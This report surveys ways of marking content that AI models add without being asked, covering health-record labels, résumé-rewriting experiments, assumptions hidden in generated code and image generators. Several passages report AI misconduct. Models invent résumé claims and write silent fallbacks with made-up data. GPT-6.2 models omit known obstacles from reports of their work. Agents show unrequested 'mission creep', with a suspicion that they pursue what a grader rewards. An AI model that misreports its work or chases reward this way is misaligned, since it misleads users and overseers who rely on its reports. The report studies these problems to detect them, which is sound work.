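These labels show whether a claim was checked, not whether it came from the user or the model. If Hale typed the details into a chat, "Leeds" would get the same "unverified-inference" label as "award-winning", because a user's message isn't on the list. If Hale put the details in a file and the model read it, "Leeds" could get the file label. A model could also make up a label. Morrison acknowledges this and forbids software to treat a label as proof that the check took place. If the label includes a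 reference, the receiving program can repeat the check, and it must do so before counting the label towards the three-source threshold. Some checks can't be repeated, such as confirming the identity of a program whose connection has since closed.

Health care is much closer to an adopted standard. HL7 develops standards for health data, including FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging patient records. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes how to label records that AI has produced or changed. The November 2026 text is a trial-use working version, not yet an authorised publication. It requires the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") on every record that AI has influenced in any way. A second label can mark the exact field, such as a diagnosis of *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood. An optional provenance record can identify the model, its instructions, the patient data it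 received and the people who reviewed the result.

HL7 made the label compulsory after circulating a draft for comment in January 2026, and also added a way to record how certain an AI inference is. As with the Tariana suffixes, the requirement makes a missing label informative, because a record without one should be free of AI influence if everybody follows the guide. However, HL7 warns that software should not treat a missing provenance record as a sign that no AI was involved. HL7 also explains that every label is a declaration by the system that produced the data, because the guide doesn't cover detecting AI use.

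The labels show that AI was involved but not what it added. In one of the January draft's examples, AI reads a PDF of a patient's blood test and turns it into FHIR records. HL7 says all of those records should carry the label, so a result the AI copied correctly would look the same as one it made up. The optional provenance record is more useful because it can store the instructions and the source documents, and anyone who has them can compare the finished record with what the AI was given.

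### What 180 résumé runs show

Takano's résumé experiment best shows which additions marks would have to cover. It counted the additions by type and recorded which ones a careful reader missed, but it didn't test any marks.

Takano wrote two job advertisements for each of the ten imaginary résumés, one a close match and the other more of a stretch. Each résumé had a list of true claims and a list of plausible things the candidate lacked, such as a certificate or a software skill. Each advertisement also contained a trap, a requirement that the candidate didn't meet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé for each advertisement three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 180 runs. The rewritten résumé then became the basis for practice interview questions and feedback, so an invented certificate could reappear in an interview question.

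The plain pipeline used the kind of prompt a developer might write. The strict prompt added rules against making unsupported claims, strengthening qualifiers, moving experience from one field to another, and covering up gaps. In the third condition, the model used the plain prompt and a person corrected each rewrite against the list of true claims. A *finding* is any unsupported, altered or overstated claim that the judging model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, identified.

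| | Plain pipeline | Strict prompt | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites with at least one finding | 96.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Findings per rewrite | 6.80 | 0.92 | 2.82 |

The strict prompt removed most of the findings and cost almost nothing. It eliminated all invented identities and all dropped qualifiers, but left 40 new unsupported claims in 60 rewrites, even though the rules forbade such claims. The table shows a weaker result for human review, but the difference between 50.0% and 75.0% could be chance. Before review, 47% of rewrites implied that the candidate met the trap requirement. Review reduced this to 2%, compared with 5% under the strict prompt, probably because the reviewer's last step was to check every requirement in the advertisement.

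The reviewer's results by type are more useful for designing marks.

| Type of finding | Before review | After review | What a mark would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | The added name or contact details |
| Item from the list of things the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | The added claim |
| Other new unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | The added claim |
| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | The new wording and the original |
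| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | The missing word |

In the first three rows, which make up 297 of the 413 findings, the model added something that a tag or note could point to. In the other 116, it changed what the candidate had said. A tag on "led the project" isn't much help unless the reader can see that the original was "helped with the project", and if the model drops the word "basic", there is nothing to tag. A scheme that marks only additions would handle about 28% of the findings badly. Takano recommends software that lines up each new sentence with its source and tracks the qualifiers, which is the comparison form with a special check for missing words.

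The marks would also have to cover small, believable claims. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed 111 of the 244 new unsupported claims. A model that marked only its most doubtful additions would mostly point out errors that people already catch. The trap that worked best also differed only slightly from the truth, such as turning marketing experience into employer-branding strategy.

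Candidates with two careers may need marks the most. Four of the résumés combined two fields, and the model altered more roles and responsibilities when the fields were further apart. There were 12 such changes for a designer who also built websites and 36 for a German lawyer who also worked in localisation (adapting products for other countries). This pattern is tentative because there was only one résumé at each distance.

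A newer model, Claude Fable 5, also had the problem. It rewrote each résumé once for each advertisement with the plain prompt, and 90.0% of its 20 rewrites had at least one finding, with an average of 4.65 per rewrite. It invented no identities and fell for only 10.5% of the traps, but more than half of its findings were new unsupported claims. Takano didn't test the strict prompt on this model, so its error rate with that prompt could be much lower.

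The only reviewer also designed the experiment, which might have made the traps easier to spot, and one rewrite mistakenly went through without corrections. The judging model is least reliable on new and altered claims, the two largest groups in the table. The experiment used ten invented résumés, and real ones are messier. No run tested the combination Takano recommends, the strict prompt with human review.

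### How far an automatic comparison goes

A partial version of the comparison already exists. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had three small models rewrite 25 imaginary résumés for job advertisements that they had designed to tempt the models into errors. They looked for four kinds:

- technology that did not exist at the time of the job, such as a 2022 tool in a 2018 role;
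- terms from the wrong field, such as Microsoft's cloud services in a job that used only Amazon's;
- bullet points that the model had merged or deleted;
- invented facts, such as a certificate or a performance figure.

To catch the wrong cloud services, a program makes a list of the cloud providers in each job description before and after the rewrite. It flags the job if

after \ before ≠ ∅

that is, if the new version names at least one provider that the old one didn't. The program recognises 257 services by name and doesn't need a language model, so the rewriting model can't talk it out of a warning. The same kind of check would work for anything with a complete list of names, such as medicines.

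Without any protection, the models made between 2.48 and 5.36 detectable errors per résumé, mostly cloud services from the wrong provider. For GPT-4.1-nano at its least random setting, a prompt with strict rules was enough to reduce the count to zero. This result isn't directly comparable with Takano's 50.0%, because the two studies counted different things. Indukuri and Agrawal's check for invented facts looks only at company names and job titles. It probably raised a false alarm when "Senior Data Analyst" became "Lead Data Analyst", yet it would miss a sentence like "Reduced API latency by 90%" added to a job description that had no such figure. The full system's score of zero for wrong cloud services is also weak evidence, because the program that removed them also counted them.

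A more general comparison could at least show that the 90% is new, but only the candidate or someone else who knows the job could say whether it is true.

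## How can unstated design choices be marked in code?

A developer can expose an unstated choice in code by running the program, for example by giving a function an empty list to see what it does. But developers test what they think of, which is mostly what they asked for. A program can pass all of those tests and still do the wrong thing for its user, which Wu calls "working-but-wrong" code. Giving the model the same request again often doesn't expose the choice either, so the developer needs the model or another tool to point it out.

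### Five choices in a login program

Wu's main example is a prompt for a login system that checks a user's details and returns a session token, a string that keeps the user logged in. A typical solution has fewer than a dozen lines and includes five design choices that the prompt didn't specify.

| Choice | What the code does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Password storage | Scrambles passwords with MD5, a method that is no longer secure | A thief who copies the stored passwords can recover many of them |
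| Token format | Returns a random identifier with no signature or expiry time | A stolen token keeps working |
| Failure policy | Raises a general error after three failed attempts | The website can't tell a locked account from a crash |
| Session storage | Keeps sessions in memory | A restart logs everybody out |
| Speed | Searches the records one by one | Logins slow down as the number of users grows |

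The obvious tests are to log in once with the right password and once with a wrong one. The program passes both, and it would also pass them with the opposite choice in every row. The alternatives behave differently, as Wu's definition of an assumption requires, but these tests don't show the difference. For example, MD5 and bcrypt, a slower and much safer method, turn the same password into different strings, which nobody sees when logging in.

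Whether most of these choices are right depends on what the program is for. Keeping sessions in memory is fine for a classroom demonstration, but a shop that restarted its server would log out every customer. Hardly any program with real passwords, however, should hash them with MD5. A plain list would give the two choices equal weight, much as Dow used the same square brackets for a safe restoration and a guess. Marks in code should therefore show how much each choice matters.

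### From a list of choices to edited lines

AssumptionMiner starts with code a model has written in the ordinary way. The tool sends the prompt and the code back to a model and tells it to list every decision the prompt did not require, with at least one realistic alternative to each. For the login program, one entry would record that the code uses MD5 and could have used bcrypt. The model also puts each entry into one of six categories, rates its severity, and gives a reason for the choice.

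Wu describes the list as something the model produces together with the code, but the published algorithm takes finished code as its input. The list is therefore made after the code is written, so it can be used on code from any source, but its stated reasons are guesses. A model can determine from the line `users = {}` that the program keeps its users in memory, but not why the author chose this, even if the author was an earlier run of the same model.

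Next, the tool links each entry to the lines it affects. It searches for words from the entry, such as "hash", in the kinds of statement where that category of choice usually appears. Then it narrows the result to the smallest block of code that contains the matches. The developer sees each entry as a card coloured red, amber or green by severity, and hovering over a card highlights the linked lines.

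If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt on the card, the tool sends a model only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side, and pastes the answer back into the program. On the login task, this changed about 40% of the code, measured by edit distance, while rewriting the whole program changed 85%. Averaged over all of Wu's tasks, the figures were 24% and 55%. Giving a model the full program and asking it to make the one change altered 31%, much closer to the tool's 24%.

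Of the 180 programs to which AssumptionMiner made small edits, 30 no longer compiled, while every program from the other methods compiled. Wu attributes most of these failures to choices that depend on each other. In the login program, for example, the tool didn't update the code that rejects a bad password, which still relied on the old hashing method.

Compiling is also an easy test to pass. For example, bcrypt mixes in a random value, so it produces a different string each time it hashes the same password. If another part of the program still hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored string, it will reject the correct password without an error message. Wu didn't run the edited programs, so the results wouldn't show a fault like this.

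The links are often wrong. On the 109 assumptions that developers had checked by hand, the tool highlighted roughly the right lines 56.9% of the time. A plain keyword search did so 60.6% of the time, although its selections were looser on average. Having a language model choose the lines raised the figure to 64.2%. In one of Wu's failure examples, the tool edited the function `parse` when the choice was in `encode`, so a developer who trusted the highlight would check the wrong function.

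### How many choices the lists catch

Wu tested the lists on 180 short Python tasks with 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. 150 of the tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of small programming problems. Wu wrote the other 30 to leave at least two choices open and to include more storage and security. The table gives the results by category for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the best single open-source model.

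| Category | Typical choice | Tasks with at least one | Assumptions | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Whether a list may be empty | 86% | 203 | 0.71 |
| Data format | Positions or values | 75% | 143 | 0.80 |
| Error policy | Error message or empty result | 81% | 166 | 0.77 |
| Persistence (storage) | Memory or database | 4% | 8 | 0.67 |
| Performance | Fast method or simple one | 76% | 151 | 0.85 |
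| Security | MD5 or bcrypt | 3% | 5 | 0.50 |

F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's entries that match the reference list, with recall R, the share of the reference list that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best open-source configuration merged the lists from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. It scored 0.816 under a lenient matching rule and 0.66 under a strict one.

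The lenient rule counts an entry as correct if the reference list for that task has an unmatched entry in the same category, even if the two describe different decisions. This rule is easy to satisfy because four of the categories each appear in at least three-quarters of the tasks. Suppose a program listed one choice from each of those four categories for every task, without looking at the code. By the table's figures, about 570 of its 720 entries would count as correct, for an F1 of about 0.82. The lenient score of 0.816 is therefore no better than this kind of guessing.

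The strict rule also requires the two descriptions to be similar in meaning, as judged by a program that compares sentences. This rule is the more useful measure, but it is still rough. Wu chose the similarity threshold that best matched human judgements of 30 pairs, and it still disagreed with six of them. The merged list also keeps only one entry per category for each task. For example, Wu's program for finding two numbers that add up to a target returns an empty list when no pair exists, and returns the first matching pair without looking for others. Both are error-policy choices, so the merged list could include only one of them.

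The results for security are weak even under the lenient rule. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found three of the five security choices and raised four false alarms, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite found four and raised six. Five cases are too few to rank the models. In one false alarm, a model marked tokens as expiring after an hour when the code had no expiry. In the login program, that mark would be worse than none because the developer would believe that a stolen token soon stops working.

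The reference lists are also a problem, because GPT-4o wrote them using the same instruction that Wu later gave to the models under test. Its strict score of 0.81 therefore partly measures agreement with itself. Other models are at a disadvantage, because the scoring counts a real choice that GPT-4o overlooked as a mistake. For the 30 new tasks, the developers checked only the entries GPT-4o had listed, and nobody checked the lists for the other 150. The true number of silent choices could be well above 3.8 per task.

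### Specifications, plans and comments

Developers can also mark choices before any code exists. GitHub's Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from 2025, has the model write a specification first. Where the request leaves something open, the template requires "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" in square brackets, followed by a specific question. The template's example is a request for a login that doesn't specify how users should sign in. Like the blank for Robin Hale's years of experience, the marker takes the place of an invented answer. A later version of the instructions limited each specification to three markers and required the model to fill the remaining gaps with reasonable guesses, recorded in an assumptions section.

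A specification of what a program should do may not mention a choice like MD5, which concerns how the program does it. Worked examples can settle some choices that the description leaves out. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* includes a problem that asks for the smallest possible sum of a list of distinct positive integers under certain conditions. If the words "distinct positive" were removed, the description would allow negative numbers and there would be no smallest sum. But the prompt also gives a sample answer of 18, which only makes sense if the numbers are positive and distinct.

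The study tested ten models on two sets of problems after making the wording vaguer, deleting a requirement or adding typing errors. On HumanEval, where each problem has only a short description, 40 programs went from failing to passing for every 100 that went from passing to failing. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems also have separate constraints and worked examples, 99 did. Part of this difference arose because the changes removed misleading hints, so the examples don't account for all of it. Examples are still easy to add to a specification, and they settle a choice in a form that the developer can test.

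Several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, can also write a plan for the user to approve before they edit anything. Plans suit large decisions, such as which database to use. Software architects have long recorded decisions of this size by hand, along with the alternatives they rejected, and Wu modelled AssumptionMiner's entries on those records. But many small choices arise only while the model is writing the code. In early trials on the 30 new tasks, Wu had a model list the questions it would ask before coding, and compared them with the choices in the finished code. The questions scored 0.37, against 0.59 for AssumptionMiner's instruction. (A plain request to list the assumptions in the code scored 0.41, so the wording of the instruction matters too.)

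Some agents now ask questions while they work. According to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model can ask a question in Codex, the company's coding agent, and continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on a sensible assumption where appropriate, but waits if the decision is consequential. An unanswered question would make a good mark because it already describes the choice, and the tool would only have to add what the model did without a reply.

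Comments in the code are the closest equivalent to inline tags in prose. They sit beside the relevant line and stay with the file when someone copies it. They can also remain in the finished work because the computer ignores them, whereas tags in a biography have to be removed. But models seldom use comments to disclose choices. Wu tested a program that looked for design decisions only in the comments and built-in descriptions of generated code, and it scored 0.225 under the lenient rule and 0.079 under the strict one. It did best on data formats, since descriptions often mention what a function returns, and found none of the storage or security choices.

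A developer could ask the model to mark unstated design choices with a fixed label, such as "ASSUMPTION: sessions are lost on restart", and then search the whole project for it. The label would go out of date if someone later moved the sessions to a database without removing the comment.

### Diffs and end-of-task summaries

After an agent finishes, the developer usually gets a summary and a *diff*, which shows the lines the agent added and removed. Like the comparison form in prose, a diff is complete, but the line with MD5 looks the same as the lines the user asked for. A summary could point out the choices, if the model includes them and the developer reads it closely.

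In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page, to study how well students understand code they make with AI. One group used an agent that edited their files, showed each edit for approval and summarised its work. The other group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group met more requirements and finished sooner, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given function was for. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

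The study suggests that diffs and summaries don't make up for the understanding people get from writing the code. Someone who can't say which functions a program contains is unlikely to notice what one of them does with an empty list. The study doesn't show that diffs and summaries are useless, because no group used the agent without them.

Diffs are also long, so an unrequested edit can get lost among the requested ones. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks changes more coarsely, on a chart of the project's main functions, usually no more than eight. A function's box blinks while the agent works on it, and a changed box keeps a blue ring until the developer's next action. If a developer asked for a new budget alert and the ring appeared around the login box, the unrequested edit would be easy to spot, though the ring wouldn't explain it.

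Chou and colleagues compared the chart with an ordinary chat window in a study of 16 developers, eight per group. Everyone completed the three tasks, and the two groups understood the project about equally well overall. Developers with the chart trusted the agent less and found the work more mentally demanding. Lower trust may be a good result for a tool meant to support checking, but the researchers didn't plant unrequested edits to see whether developers would catch them.

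Evidence on how often agents make such edits is mostly anecdotal. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the experienced blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives an impression, not based on a count, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra often misreads what the user wanted and that "mission creep" is common. Mowshowitz suspects that the model pursues whatever an AI grader would reward.

### Placeholders, fallbacks and omitted obstacles

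Suppose a user asks for a web page that shows today's exchange rate between the pound and the euro, but the agent has no password for the service that supplies the rates. The agent could write a fixed rate of 1.15 into the code, which is *placeholder data*. Or it could write code that contacts the service and uses 1.15 whenever the connection fails, without any warning. Programmers call this a *silent fallback*. It is harder to find because the page shows the correct rate whenever the service works, including in most tests.

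The number 1.15 is invented content, like Robin Hale's award and unlike the choices in the login program, because a developer can't decide today's exchange rate.

Here the program itself has to disclose the problem when it runs, because the people who see the rate don't see comments in the code. It could display "sample data" next to the number or "rate unavailable" instead of it. The developer also needs a note in the summary, since only the developer can fix the missing password.

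OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the same models, covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception". According to the overview that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles" from reports of their work. If the models knew about the obstacles, better detection wouldn't solve the problem.

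OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. This fits Mohammadi's finding that one added sentence eliminated almost all of a small model's unsupported claims. But because the instructions are part of Codex, developers who use the same models through another tool may have to supply similar ones. A diff can't replace these instructions, because it doesn't show work that the agent skipped.

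## What can be marked in an image?

A picture has to specify far more details than a sentence does, so the model adds most of them, and nobody could list every one. There is also no obvious place for the marks. A box around a name badge can show that the model added the badge, but a box can't mark the lighting or the style. Most designers have instead put the marks in the prompt, in a list beside the image or in data inside the file.

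### A doctor and a wedding cake

In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) discuss what image models add to very short prompts. They say that "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, tiered, white one. Suppose the doctor also wears a badge with a surname, and the cake has a couple's initials on top. The parts of the two pictures then divide as follows:

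| Prompt | Requested | Default | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | A doctor | Male, white coat | The surname on the badge |
| "a wedding cake" | A wedding cake | White, tiered | The couple's initials |

The invented details are harmless in a generic picture, but if a clinic puts the doctor on its website, patients may ask for an appointment with someone who doesn't exist.

Kasaei and Rohban call the white coat and the white icing *attribute hallucination*. If a prompt names an object without giving it any attributes, they count any attribute in the image that the prompt doesn't imply as a hallucination. They also define *object hallucination*, such as oranges in an image of "a bowl of apples", and *relation hallucination*, such as a leash connecting the two in an image of "a man and a dog". They argue that existing tests check only whether the requested things appear, so a model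 gets full marks even if every cake it draws is white.

The tests do have that gap, but "hallucination" is a poor name for the white icing because it suggests an error that a better model would avoid. A model can leave out the oranges, but any cake it draws must have a colour. Under the formal definition a chocolate cake is a hallucination too, so the count could never reach zero. Kasaei and Rohban want models to stay "neutral", but no picture of a doctor is neutral, since even a silhouette is a choice of style.

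Their examples describe a better-defined problem, because they say "consistently" and "always". One white cake is a reasonable default, while a hundred out of a hundred show a habit. Researchers can measure the habit only across many pictures. One measure, *fairness discrepancy*, is the distance between the shares a model produces, p, and some target shares, p̄:

FD = ‖p̄ − p‖₂

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) reports a gender score of 0.564 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model. If the target is an even split, this score means about 90% of the people were of one sex. A user would learn more from a note with that figure than from the word "hallucination", but calculating it requires generating hundreds of pictures.

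Sometimes the model invents the whole picture. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi et al., 2026) uses the term *default images* for near-identical pictures that the image generator Midjourney produces for unrelated prompts, typically because it doesn't recognise the words. For example, *pagpag*, the Tagalog name for a dish of scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

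Simonen and colleagues tried 130 prompts that were likely to cause this, including rare names, misspellings, web addresses and Finnish words. They found ten recurring pictures among the 520 resulting images, including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. They then analysed 757,728 images that Midjourney had made from users' short prompts. They grouped the images that looked alike and discarded any group whose prompts shared words or meaning, and still found recurring pictures. Long prompts with familiar words rarely cause the problem, so most users may never see it.

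A default image needs only one mark, a message that the system probably didn't understand the request. The message matters because the picture is often attractive, and Simonen and colleagues suggest that people may imagine a connection between it and their request.

### The prompt that the generator received

In many products, a language model rewrites the user's request before an image generator sees it. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* explains that this happens automatically and that the new wording is returned in a field called `revised_prompt`. In the guide's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt describes both animals as "cute and friendly", adds a warm style, and puts the scarf on the otter, although the original wording could also mean that the cat wears it.

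Showing the two prompts side by side does for images what the comparison form does for prose. Ordinary software can highlight the new words, and the user can delete them. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents the same field for OpenAI image models that Microsoft hosts. Developers receive the field, but ordinary users see it only if the product displays it. The revised prompt is also far from a complete list of additions. In the example, it still doesn't mention the background or the animals' poses.

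Hidden rewriting became a public issue in February 2024, when Google suspended Gemini's image generation of people three weeks after launching the feature. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) reported that users had received pictures of a female pope and a Black founding father of the United States. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

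Platformer reported that Gemini had been rewriting prompts to make its images more diverse. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that this was one possible cause of the feature's errors. Under such a system, "portrait of a chef" could become "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions. Senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's public explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, which doesn't mention rewriting. It says Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

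Google was responding to a real problem. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis which found that Stable Diffusion rarely depicted doctors, lawyers and judges as women. A generic chef can be shown as any ethnicity, but the ethnicity of the founding fathers is a matter of historical record, so the same kind of addition made their picture false.

If prompt rewriting was the cause, showing users the rewritten prompt would have revealed the added words. If Google had instead trained the preference into the image model, the rewritten prompt would have shown no sign of it.

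### Lists and graphs of the model's guesses

A system can also list its guesses about the picture before it draws anything. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editable list of this kind, called a *belief graph*. A language model reads the prompt and lists the things that may appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. It separates things the prompt mentions, things it doesn't mention (such as a fork in a picture of breakfast) and background matters such as style and time of day.

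Each guess has a probability. For "homemade breakfast on a wooden table", the graph might show a 35% probability for a fork and 9% for American food. The user can correct any entry, and the system then rewrites the prompt to match.

Each entry also has an importance score from 0 to 1, since the type of food matters more than the type of wood. One of the three versions that Hahn and colleagues built uses this score to decide what to ask the user about. It multiplies an entry's importance by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options:

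score = importance × (−Σ p log p)

The same score could put the guesses most worth checking at the top of a list, which would help with the endless additions. But the score depends on the language model's estimate of importance, and Hahn and colleagues treat importance as the same for every user.

The main weakness is that the graph's probabilities describe the detailed prompts that Hahn and colleagues' own system would write. They state that the image generator may behave differently. A fork could appear in the picture even if the user had removed it from the graph.

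The evidence that users benefit from the graph is also thin. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 88% thought that a graph of the things in the picture could help them. This includes 35% who chose the mildest positive answer, "could help", and 53% who thought it likely or very likely to help. The respondents were judging a proposed feature rather than reporting on their use of it. In tests with simulated users, the version that did best on nearly every measure generated its questions without using the graph.

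*ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) added reasons to the graph. For a book cover about a magician, one feature might be a cartoon style and another a bright blue background, with a link explaining that such colours are typical of cartoons. The language model must also quote evidence for each feature from the user's text or reference images. That makes the graph something like a provenance record, since a feature without evidence is probably the model's own idea.

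People rated the graphs for 280 of their own design ideas and gave them an average of 4.22 out of 5 for matching what they had in mind. Pictures made with a graph fitted people's ideas about as well as those made without one (3.98 against 4.02), so the benefit was in showing the guesses. The graph didn't show everything, because the image service rephrased the prompt again before drawing, with or without a graph.

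Before they saw any picture, the participants had also listed the features they wanted. Their written descriptions stated 49% of these outright and implied another 35%. The remaining 16% were only weakly implied, unrelated to the description or in conflict with it. A model that added nothing would miss about half of what people want, and even one that guessed very well would miss some of the rest. An editable list lets people add what they forgot to mention.

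People may need to see the list of assumptions before they see the picture. *reComposer* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Apple that shows its assumptions first, such as the age of a cartoon character, and lets the user confirm or reject them. Eight professionals who make images at work each tried the tool and an ordinary chat interface on a task of their own. Six reviewed and corrected the tool's assumptions. One made sure that the people in a training picture matched the staff at their workplace.

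In the chat interface, a marketing manager who wanted a clay style forgot to ask for it and got an animated style. The manager never corrected this and was surprised when the researchers pointed it out. Another participant, who started without a firm idea, stopped making substantial changes after seeing the first picture and described "just reacting to what it's already created".

The study is small, all the participants worked for the researchers' company, and nobody counted the assumptions that the tool failed to list. But it suggests people don't want to decide everything. An engineer who was "not really good with colors" happily left them to the model. The tool lets users set how strictly the generator should follow each element, from a loose guide to "locked". These settings also record which parts the user cares about.

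*Wizmos* (2026) instead lets users attach controls to words in the prompt to explore attributes that those words leave open. Because the prompt is text, it can be marked even where the picture can't, as with lighting. A mark on "doctor", for example, could show that the model had to choose the doctor's age.

### Reading choices from inside the generator

All of these lists come from a language model's guesses or a user's edits. Researchers have also tried to read the choices from the image generator itself. Most of this work uses *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, the model's internal numbers, called *activations*, contain information about the final picture.

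Zaleska and colleagues looked for where in a model attributes are determined when the prompt leaves them open. They generated pictures from vague prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate program to label each one, for example as male or female. For each layer, they then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. The probes did better on layers that relate parts of the picture to each other (self-attention) than on layers that bring in the prompt (cross-attention).

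A successful probe shows that the information is present in a layer, but not that the layer affects the picture. Zaleska and colleagues therefore also changed the activations H by pushing them in the direction s that the probe had learned:

H′ = H + αs

α sets the strength of the push. Applying the push in two to four layers reduced the gender score from 0.564 to 0.087, or from about 90% one sex to about 56%. Another method, DiffLens, came closer to an even split on gender and age. Researchers also have to choose in advance the one question each probe is used to answer.

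Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) removed that restriction in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They trained a language model to answer free-form questions from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated images. Some questions are about details that the prompt didn't specify, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is "capital letter a".

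The table shows how often different methods answered questions about unprompted details correctly at step 6 of 28, when the picture is still blurred.

| What the method could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 35.9% |
| A vision model's view of the blurred picture | 43.5% |
| The generator's activations | 66.6% |

Many of the questions are evidently easy to guess, so the first row is the right baseline. The activations raised that score by about 31 percentage points, and the blurred picture raised it by about eight. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while colours, clothing and textures became clearer later. The researchers tested only one image model, and another AI model judged the answers.

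A product could use this method to warn a user about an unstated choice before the picture is finished. But a third of the answers were wrong, and a list with that many errors would mislead people. Once the picture is finished, an ordinary vision model can be used to check it for unstated choices.

The activations also don't show which details the user left open. To identify those, Yamamoto and colleagues gave a language model the prompt and the finished picture, and told it to ask only about what the prompt didn't specify. The same comparison could produce a list of additions for any generator, including those whose activations are secret.

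### Invented detail in real photographs

When a model edits a photograph, anything it adds is a claim about a real scene. Suppose the conference organisers have only a small, blurred photograph of Robin Hale, and a model sharpens it. Many sharp faces would look the same when blurred, and the model produces only one of them. It may also turn a smudge on Hale's uniform into a badge with readable letters.

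Some added detail has a basis. In 2023, a Reddit user photographed a deliberately blurred picture of the Moon with a Samsung phone, and the phone added craters that the picture didn't show. The Moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so there were good grounds for adding the craters. There would be no such grounds for the shape of Hale's nose.

An edited photograph is easier to mark when the original is available, because software can compare the two. This works well if the model has filled in one area. But sharpening changes nearly every pixel, so a plain comparison would highlight almost the whole picture and wouldn't separate recovered detail from invented detail.

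An *uncertainty map* tries to do that by colouring each part of the picture according to how unsure the model is. One simple way to make a map is to enhance the photograph K times with different random starting points and measure how much each pixel varies:

uᵢ = √[ (1/K) Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ)² ]

Here xᵢₖ is the brightness of pixel i in run k, and x̄ᵢ is its average over all the runs. The map measures disagreement between runs, not error. If a model gave Hale the same wrong nose in every run, the map would show no warning there. The same problem would arise if a model wrote "she" in every draft of the biography. The map also treats all pixels alike, although a few pixels can change a letter on a badge.

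Software can store the location of an edit in the image file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a picture. The history lists actions, such as cropping or editing, and can record that a trained model produced the content. It can also include the coordinates of the region an action changed, so a viewing program could outline Hale's badge. The standard also allows the history to include inputs such as the prompt.

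The editing software supplies the information and doesn't have to include the changed region. A valid signature shows who signed the history and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the history is complete. Screenshots and many websites remove the history. In a picture generated from scratch, the changed region is the whole image, so its coordinates wouldn't separate a requested coat from an invented badge.

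Art conservators mark their additions in the picture itself. When paint is missing, they can fill the gap with *tratteggio*, a technique that Cesare Brandi and colleagues developed in Rome in the 1940s. It uses fine vertical lines of colour that blend with the surrounding paint at normal viewing distance but are visible up close. Where there is too little evidence of what was lost, conservators may use a plain neutral tone instead, which is like leaving a blank in a text.

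An image model could give invented areas a fine pattern that appears when the viewer zooms in. Unlike C2PA data, the pattern would survive a full-resolution screenshot, but shrinking or compressing the image could destroy it. People who see the picture on a phone may also never zoom in.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI-made images, audio, video and text. Companies that provide generators must give the output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a less intrusive disclosure is enough.

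The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the machine-readable mark.

None of these duties requires separate marks for the parts of a work. One mark on the file is enough, so a photograph of Hale with an invented badge could have the same mark as a picture of a person who doesn't exist. A company could add C2PA coordinates to show the difference, but Article 50 doesn't require them.

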